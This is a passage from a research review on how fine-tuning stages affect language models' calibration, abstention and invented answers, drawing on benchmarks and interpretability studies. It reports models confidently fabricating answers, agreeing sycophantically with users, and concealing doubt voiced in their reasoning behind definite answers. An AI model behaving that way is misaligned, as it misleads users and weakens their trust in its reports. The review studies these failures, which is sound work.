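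Huang and colleagues then tried label smoothing. Ordinary SFT trains the model to give the next token in the example answer a probability of 100%. Smoothing of 0.1 lowers that target to 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary, which penalizes extreme confidence.

| Model | SFT dataset | ECE on MMLU, ordinary SFT | ECE on MMLU, smoothed SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 |
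| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the error in every row and changed accuracy by about one point at most. The error also depended on the training examples. Llama 3 8B had three times as much error after training on Alpaca as after OpenHermes, although both runs used only SFT. Someone comparing two developers' chat models could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of preference training.

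These results don't contradict the theory of semantic calibration, which predicts calibration only on text like the training data. After SFT, the relevant training data are the instruction examples, which MMLU may not resemble. The theory also assumes that developers stop training before the loss on unseen text begins to rise, as they usually do in pretraining. Several passes over a small instruction dataset could violate that assumption.

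The evidence that preference fine-tuning causes miscalibration is weaker than the early history suggests. SFT can cause substantial miscalibration on its own. DPO worsened calibration in the Mistral comparison, but Leng and colleagues often found lower calibration error after PPO than before it. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that also take images, reports no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning.

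### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong

Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. Fine-tuning causes a bigger problem if it also makes a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. They took 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, sampled 12 answers to each question and used the variation among them to predict whether the model was right. They call the result calibration, but they measured it as AUROC, which shows how well the predictions rank right answers above wrong ones.

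| Dataset | Sampling | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One wording, 12 samples | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| TriviaQA | Six wordings, 2 samples each | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | One wording, 12 samples | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Natural Questions | Six wordings, 2 samples each | 77.9% | 73.1% |

When every sample used the same wording, the chat model's score was 8 to 10 points lower than the base model's. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases closed about half of the gap and barely changed the base model's score. The chat model's answers agreed partly because the question was always worded the same way, so agreement under one wording was a poor sign that it knew the answer.

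The method may overstate the loss. If a chat model gives its most common answer 99% of the time on one question and 99.99% of the time on another, 12 samples will usually be identical in both cases. The token probabilities could still differ, and a temperature correction like Kadavath and colleagues' could recover the difference. Either way, a user who repeats a question a few times gets less warning from the chat model. The Llama 2 pair can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

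### Asking for confidence in words

Distorted probabilities would matter less if a fine-tuned model could state its confidence accurately. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This was good news for users, who usually can't see the probabilities.

It has held up poorly in later tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six pairs of models for a percentage, and separately for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The averages below are from their MMLU results, with the fine-tuned models using the chat template.

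| Kind of confidence | Average ECE, base | Average ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Stated confidence was less well calibrated than the letter probabilities for both kinds of model, and fine-tuning made it worse still. The fine-tuned models had an error of 0.61, which is not much better than answering "90%" every time. The researchers asked about all four options, of which one is right, so that strategy would give an error of 0.65.

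However, the test is harsh on stated percentages, which don't have to add up to 100% across the four options as the letter probabilities do. It also asks the model about three wrong answers presented as its own, whereas people normally ask about the answer it chose. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the error in stated percentages by an average of 0.18. The results show that stated confidence can fail badly, but they don't directly overturn the 2023 finding.

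Miscalibration looks milder in GPT-4's forecasts of real events. In the forum post *are language models good at making predictions*, events that GPT-4 called 80% likely happened about 60% to 75% of the time, and those it called 20% likely happened 35% to 40% of the time. Its probabilities were too extreme in both directions, but events it rated as more likely did happen more often, so a user could make some use of its forecasts by moving them toward 50%.

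### Why good calibration may not extend to degenerate input

Nakkiran and colleagues limit their prediction to questions that resemble the training data. They assume that pretraining text is broad enough to include trivia and school math, but they don't expect the theory to apply to TruthfulQA, because its questions target popular misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found that their largest base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed lettered answer options.

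The theory gives almost no reason to expect good calibration on under-trained tokens. In the earlier example, correcting the model's overconfidence lowered the loss by 0.023 on each question of that kind. The benefit to training as a whole is that number multiplied by how often such questions occur. If a token never appears in the training text, the benefit is zero, so pretraining doesn't directly train the model to be less confident when that token appears. The model might carry over some caution from other strange text, but researchers would have to test for that separately. A base model's calibration on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that it becomes less confident when it can't read a token.

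Invented terms and incoherent questions pose a different problem, because the right response is to reject the question. In the closest test in this literature, Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the answer options with "none of the above". Both accuracy and calibration fell significantly, even though these were base models and the questions were otherwise ordinary. Recalibrating a fine-tuned model may not help, since a correction based on answerable questions could fail on unanswerable ones.

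Even ideal calibration might not warn the user. Suppose a base model defined entermolecule chemistry differently in each of 50 samples. Its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, would be 2%, close to the correct figure of zero. But a user who asked once would see a single definition and not how much the definitions varied.

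## What each training stage does to abstention

A badly calibrated model would do less harm if it declined to answer when it had no basis for an answer. Whether a fine-tuned model declines depends largely on how its training, starting with SFT, handled questions it couldn't answer.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

The people and models that write SFT examples often know things that the base model doesn't. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from such examples. If a question is familiar, the model can lower its loss by giving the right answer. If it isn't, the model can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", and define it as the distribution *P* over answers that minimizes the total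 loss *L* on the unfamiliar examples:

*P*_unf = argmin over *P* of Σ *L*(*P*, *s_i*)

Here *s_i* is the training signal for example *i*, such as the answer to imitate or the reward function. *P* doesn't depend on the question, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model's answers would move toward this guess as test questions became less familiar.

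The experiment used Llama 2 7B. A trivia question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 answers sampled from the base model were wrong. Three models were then trained on the same questions with different answers.

| Answers in the training data | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
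| The same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random | "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

The random assignment is an important control because it gave the model just as many admissions of ignorance to imitate, but the model didn't learn when to use them.

In a multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues, models' answers to unfamiliar test questions moved toward the mix of correct answers to the unfamiliar questions in their training data. The researchers called a question unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter less than about 70% probability. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model moved toward 50% B and 50% C, while a model trained on evenly spread answers moved toward 25% for each letter.

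The same thing happened with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average reward is:

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

When abstaining lost 3 points, the same penalty as a wrong answer, guessing had the higher expected score at any *p* above zero, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. Without a penalty for abstaining, guessing had the higher expected score only when *p* was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained. The researchers had first used SFT to make the models abstain on 40% or 50% of questions, so reinforcement learning had plenty of abstentions to reward.

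Reward models have the same weakness. A reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether or not they were true, when the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all correct, and low scores when those examples were all incorrect.

Kang and colleagues then used reward models to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of films and books. They trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5, which was independent of what Llama 2 had learned, and another on text from Llama 2 7B. The first greatly overrated unfamiliar claims.

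| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's own text | 64% | 80% |

The SFT model's answer to a question about the television show *Sam and Friends* described a small, yellow, furry dog and its owner, Jimmy. The answer from the model trained with the more cautious reward model stated only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. Training with either reward model gave better results than SFT, so even a flawed reward model can reduce invention if its training labels reflect whether claims are true.

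### Applying this to degenerate input

Kang and colleagues limited their account to questions that resemble the fine-tuning examples in style but require knowledge the base model lacks. A question about entermolecule chemistry fits that description. If every obscure science question in the SFT data has a confident paragraph as its answer, the model should answer this one the same way. Similarly, if every request to describe an image in that data is followed by a description, a model may learn to write one even when the image is missing.

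The account applies less clearly to under-trained tokens. Kang and colleagues expect input unlike the fine-tuning data to produce nonsense rather than plausible errors, and an under-trained token may count as such input even in an ordinary sentence. OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta, which was trained only on demonstrations, sometimes defined these tokens and sometimes replied "I don't understand".

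Where the account applies, SFT alone could lead a model to invent answers confidently. A later preference stage could strengthen or weaken that tendency, depending on which answers it rewards.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can also make a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, a large set of factual questions and sampled 170 answers to each. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

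The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorized everything and its accuracy on test questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well, with accuracy in percent:

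accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional tenth of the dataset made up of facts that the base model didn't know and that the model learned in training. The damage was greatest when the model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

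Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without supporting knowledge.

In a dataset that was half known and half unknown questions, replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know" prevented the loss of accuracy from long training. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. So it answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% without the replacement.

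Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and reproduced the main result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts that weren't in the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts.

To find out why a model forgets old facts when it learns new ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught it the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should reduce its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million new facts, that accuracy fell by 39 points after training on the names but by no more than 4 after training on the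 codes. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model forgets old facts mainly because new facts about similar names interfere with them.

This is good evidence against a general answering habit as the main cause of forgetting. It doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, who studied replies to questions the base model couldn't answer. A model that has learned to match a million codes to countries might still name a country for any new code, and accuracy on real places wouldn't show this.

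*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which learning new facts made a model significantly more likely to give those facts as answers, even in irrelevant contexts. This could make a model more likely to invent answers on degenerate input, where little in the prompt favors a different answer.

### Abstention from the base model to the finished one

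Researchers can use AbstentionBench to follow abstention through a whole training pipeline. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. Some of the questions closely resemble degenerate input. For example, OLMo 7B invented an Italian speech about national security when asked to translate an audio file that wasn't attached.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 base models with the Tülu 3 models built on them, testing the latter after each stage of training. They used a small Llama 3.1 model to classify whether each reply abstained. On a hand-labeled sample, it agreed with the labels 88% of the time and detected 83% of the abstentions. The table gives averages across the datasets.

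| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 8B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

DPO raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes. RLVR lowered it by one or two points, which is small given the judge's error rate, but recall fell at both sizes.

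SFT barely changed the 8B model's average recall because opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Recall tended to rise for most kinds of questions but fell sharply for those whose context lacks a necessary detail, such as a math problem with a number missing. These questions make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 question sets. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that Tülu's training data contain few such questions. That would fit Kang and colleagues' account, since a model trained only on complete problems has no example of pointing out a missing detail.

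The base models' scores are less reliable than the others. Kirichenko and colleagues applied a chat template only to the fine-tuned models, so the base models had to continue the question. They had checked the judge only on replies from GPT-4o and an instruction-tuned Llama model, and a base model's continuations are harder to classify. We therefore can't be sure how much SFT changed abstention overall. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints used a chat template.

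### What this does to the hypothesis

In Tülu 3, the preference stage made models answer unanswerable questions less often. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 57% of them after SFT and 47% after DPO. This is direct evidence against the claim that preference training generally makes models invent more. SFT did the clearest harm, on questions with missing details, and RLVR then caused a small loss.

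The result may be largely due to the training data. Tülu's data include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, and other CoCoNot examples make up seven of AbstentionBench's 30 question sets. Because caveats count as abstention, some of the improvement could also come from better warnings on replies that still offer an answer. Better warnings would still be evidence against the idea that preference training removes doubt.

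Meta's instruction-tuned 8B model, which went through several rounds of SFT and DPO, reached a recall of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the final Tülu model built on the same base. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's team matched its instruction examples to what Llama 3 had learned in pretraining, which might have helped. But the advantage didn't hold at 70B, where Meta's model scored 0.64 and Tülu's scored 0.66.

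Preference training also has no consistent effect on other habits in Tülu 3. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked behaviors the models had learned from quirks in the SFT data. DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened some of these behaviors and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. A tendency to answer incomplete questions could therefore survive preference training even if overall abstention improves.

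AbstentionBench doesn't measure how certain the remaining answers sound. The DPO model could sound more confident in the 47% it still answered than the previous checkpoint did in its 57%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that overconfidence on answerable multiple-choice questions rose from the SFT checkpoint to the preference-trained one in each of four open model families, including OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The average increase was 9.3 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

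After preference training, the same models became more overconfident on one test but made better decisions on another, which used short questions and a prompt that rewarded abstention. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0.75 and a wrong answer earned 0, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. All the checkpoints scored worse than a model that always abstained, but in every family the preference-trained checkpoint beat the SFT one. The models may have improved partly by answering more questions correctly, so the scores alone don't show that they abstained more often.

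Moon also found that a prompt's wording could affect abstention more than the stated reward. Under the 0.75-point rule, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.9 points changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A ten-point difference between training stages is therefore small compared with the effect a prompt can have, and the difference might be larger or smaller with another prompt.

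Moon didn't test base models or unanswerable questions, so this only partly replicates the Tülu result on newer models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B simply agreed with users, and that RLVR didn't undo the change. A model that accepts a user's mistaken opinion may also accept the premise of a nonsense question, though it could do one without the other.

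### Why reasoning training can reduce abstention

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruction-tuned models they were built from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
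| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |

The reported 24% average drop in abstention is in percentage points. In relative terms, the two reasoning models abstained 30% and 39% less often on questions they should have declined to answer. Abstention also got worse on math and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. In one example, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the details from a problem about a ladder sliding down a wall. The reasoning from s1.1 included repeated statements that the ladder's length was missing, and it tried several lengths, none of which resolved the problem. The final answer was 6√2 meters per second, with no caveat.

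When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more abstentions on both unanswerable and answerable questions, so not all of the doubt in the reasoning was useful. s1.1 was trained to question itself at length, so a remark such as "Wait" may be routine checking rather than a sign that something is missing.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally raised its accuracy, while abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 was less consistent, with recall on graduate-level science questions of 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. Its average recall across the benchmark was 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, so not all reasoning models abstain as rarely as the two in the table.

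RLVR encourages models to guess if the checker gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Abstaining then scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. Kang and colleagues created a similar incentive in an experiment that deducted 3 points for either abstaining or answering wrongly.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce refusals on unanswerable math problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost abstention with little loss of accuracy. The training problems and rewards therefore affect abstention more than reinforcement learning itself does.

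SFT can also pass on a reasoning model's behavior. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of the full DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model's lower recall is therefore at most an indirect effect of reinforcement learning.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

The effect of reasoning has held up better in later tests than the benefit of preference training, mainly because more researchers have tested it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B. They used 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 grade-school math problems, some with a necessary number removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information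 might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

Overall, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models. Tsvilodub and colleagues' main statistic compares the gap between the two skills, so part of this contrast could come from the reasoning models' higher accuracy on answerable questions. The researchers also report that the reasoning models abstained less well than people who took a similar test.

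On unanswerable questions, the models usually identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept reasoning, often making more attempts at a solution. If that is typical, models fail less because they miss the gap than because they don't act on it.

Comparing two finished models still can't isolate the effect of one training stage, because the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions may have learned from different examples throughout fine-tuning. Changing the reasoning effort of a single model avoids this problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4, using robot instructions for which the correct response was to abstain, and found that the model abstained less when it reasoned more. On average, the six models tested abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction referred to something missing, but only 2.6% of the time when it was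 ambiguous.

Robot tasks with smaller models gave a similar result. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), asking for reasoning in the prompt slightly improved abstention in a model with 2 billion parameters but worsened it in models with 8 to 32 billion. In the same paper, models fine-tuned to abstain scored almost as well when the researchers replaced the images with random ones or removed them, because the models had learned from the wording alone which questions usually called for abstention. A model with a high abstention score might therefore decline to answer about a missing image without having detected that it was missing.

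Some recent models abstain often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about real people, places and other things, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.93% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 49.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%. The first two are reasoning models, so a model can go through reasoning training and still decline many questions.

The same test shows that chat models with similar knowledge can abstain at very different rates. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a suitable description for 38.80% of the questions. Llama invented an answer to 30% and declined the remaining 31.2%, while Gemma invented an answer to 58.67% and declined only 2.5%.

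## How models detect unfamiliar input internally

A model that rarely declines to answer, like Gemma 2 9B, may have no internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, or it may have one and answer anyway. If a fine-tuned model still has that sign while it invents an answer, fine-tuning has hidden the model's confusion without removing it. Researchers look for these signs in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

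### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search the activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few latents out of a very large set. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the activations, and many become active only for something a person can recognize, such as positive sentiment.

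They asked the models for facts about more than 34,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. At the last token of each name, they then scored every latent:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. To find latents that worked across all four categories, they ranked each latent by its lowest score in any category. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name latent, while "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name latent. These altered titles resemble the made-up terms in PhantomBench.

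The unknown-name latent often fails to activate for unfamiliar names, though. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latent was active for 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested as a replication. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, but a model that relied on this latent alone would probably still fail to flag many unfamiliar names.

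### Changing the signal changes the answer

A latent that responds to unfamiliar names might have no effect on what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues therefore changed the activations *x* of the chat models directly, by adding a multiple α of the latent's direction *d*:

*x* ← *x* + α*d*

Researchers put 100 questions about unknown names in each category to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost all of them, and adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly fewer than it did unmodified. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. With the known-name direction added, it made up an answer.

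These changes were large, about twice the size of the activations, and the effect didn't grow steadily with α. Without them, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to it. At α = 400 it generated a reply that it couldn't find any information about him, but at α = 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

Removing the signal is a more convincing test because it doesn't push the model into such an unusual state. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, the model declined to answer far less often. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results, and in Llama, adding the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

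The autoencoders learned these directions from the base models, but the directions controlled refusals in the chat models. Apparently, pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and fine-tuning connected it to refusing. Gemma 2's developers say they included training examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. A model fine-tuned without such examples might keep the signal but never learn to refuse because of it.

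The same directions affect how a model looks up facts. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, normally collect facts about a name and carry them to where the answer begins. Some of these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced attention even to famous names, although for Gemma 2 9B's top latent the reduction was significant in only one of ten comparisons with random latents. An unfamiliar name may therefore both weaken the lookup and encourage a refusal. If the model doesn't refuse, it has to build its answer from the rest of the question, which would explain why invented answers usually have the right form.

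Asking the model about its own knowledge is less useful. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-name direction pushed it only slightly further toward "yes".

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable component and maps how that component's features (similar to latents) affect one another on a given prompt.

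When Haiku continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The same weights produced both replies, so fine-tuning had left the base model's tendency to guess in place and added something that blocks it in conversation.

The chat format itself turns on a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". The model therefore declines by default and answers only when features that signal familiarity are active.

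The researchers checked this by changing the features. Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified". But turning on the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than anything in the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

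This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made Haiku decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, those features were inactive and Haiku responded that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

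Haiku's familiarity check thus responds at least partly to the name rather than to the fact the user asked for. An invented term built from well-known words could therefore pass such a check, especially if it contains a real name, as "levamisole dermatitis" does.

### What this could mean for under-trained tokens

An under-trained token might get past the check more easily than an unfamiliar name does. This hypothesis is based on how models misread such tokens. For example, DeepSeek's model sometimes read "John Nameeee" as John McCain. If a misreading like that happens early enough, the later layers receive something close to a famous name, and the features for known names should activate and suppress the refusal. The model would then answer fluently about the wrong person, with no internal sign that the input was unfamiliar.

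A token that the model reads as a blank should have a different effect. It provides no name to recognize, so the model could still refuse by default, unless the remaining words form a different question that it can answer, as in ChatGPT's exchange about Zeus.

Being hard to predict doesn't seem to be enough for a token to activate the unknown-name signal. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between their latents and how predictable each token was. The strongest correlation in any of the three models was 0.067. But ordinary web text contains hardly any under-trained tokens, so this result is little evidence of how those tokens affect the signal.

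A direct test would use models that have both sparse autoencoders and lists of confirmed under-trained tokens, such as the Gemma family. If the hypothesis is right, tokens that a model misreads as a particular familiar word should activate the known-name latent, and blank tokens should not. Next-token uncertainty wouldn't be a conclusive test, because a model can be uncertain which of several famous names it has read and still process it as a known name.

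### Questions that the text can't answer

Models can also have trouble with questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested models on both answerable and unanswerable questions in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They used Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, older models with 11 to 30 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on instruction examples but not on preferences.

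They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. The probe used the last layer's activations for the first token of the reply. The table gives F1 scores for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. F1 is high only if a model or probe identifies most unanswerable questions without rejecting many answerable ones.

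| Model | Replies, ordinary prompt | Replies, prompt with hint | Probe, ordinary prompt | Probe, prompt with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never objected to an unanswerable question, yet the probe could usually identify one from their activations. The hint merely told the models what to do if a question had no answer. It transformed their replies but hardly changed the probe's score, so the hint probably didn't help them detect the problem. It gave them a way to act on information that was already there. (It also had a cost, since exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell by an average of 7.1 points across the three datasets.)

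A probe can detect a signal in a model's activations that the model never uses, which is the standard objection to probes. A probe might also pick up an incidental difference in how people wrote the two kinds of question. Slobodkin and colleagues tested the second possibility by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the others. It did worse on those but still far better than a probe on the model's input layer, so the signal isn't specific to one dataset.

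To test whether the signal affects the model's behavior, they erased it by changing Flan-UL2's activations at the start of each reply so that no linear classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the F1 of the model's replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The signal seems to influence the model's behavior, though far less than it could, given how accurately a probe can read it.

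These models all ignored the problem even without preference training. Their fine-tuning had left a mismatch between the information in their activations and the text they produced.

### Answers that don't depend on the image

Models that describe images may have a comparable signal. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical and other expert questions about images. They ran each question with and without its image. They labeled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, because the image seemed to have made no difference. They labeled it "non-mirage-like" if the model objected when the image was missing.

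They reworded each question several times and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another didn't. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the topic alone. On radiology questions, where chance is 50%, probes reached 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies reached 62% and 59%. Qwen's probe was only 61% accurate over all the questions, so the signal is real but fairly weak.

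Another kind of probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, did much better, with up to 97% accuracy on the radiology questions. But Ben-Levi and colleagues had also assigned the labels by comparing those two situations, so some of this accuracy may reflect how they made the labels.

These probes predict, while the image is present, whether the model's answer would have been much the same without it. They don't detect a missing image, although their name suggests they do. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their main result as correlational. Unlike Ferrando and colleagues, they didn't change the signal to see whether the replies changed.

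They suspect that mirages have two causes. A model may guess from the wording of the question and ignore the image altogether, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. To measure how much the wording helps, they compared the model's probability of the right answer *a* given the question *Q* with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

index = log P(*a* | *Q*) − log P(*a* | "What is the answer?")

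For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on a set of college-level questions and −0.41 on the radiology questions. The wording of the radiology questions made the right answer less likely, which fits the idea that the mirages on those questions come from something other than the wording. If false internal images exist, they would pose the same difficulty as a token misread as a famous name, because the model would have something definite to describe and perhaps no sign that anything was missing.

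### Before and after fine-tuning

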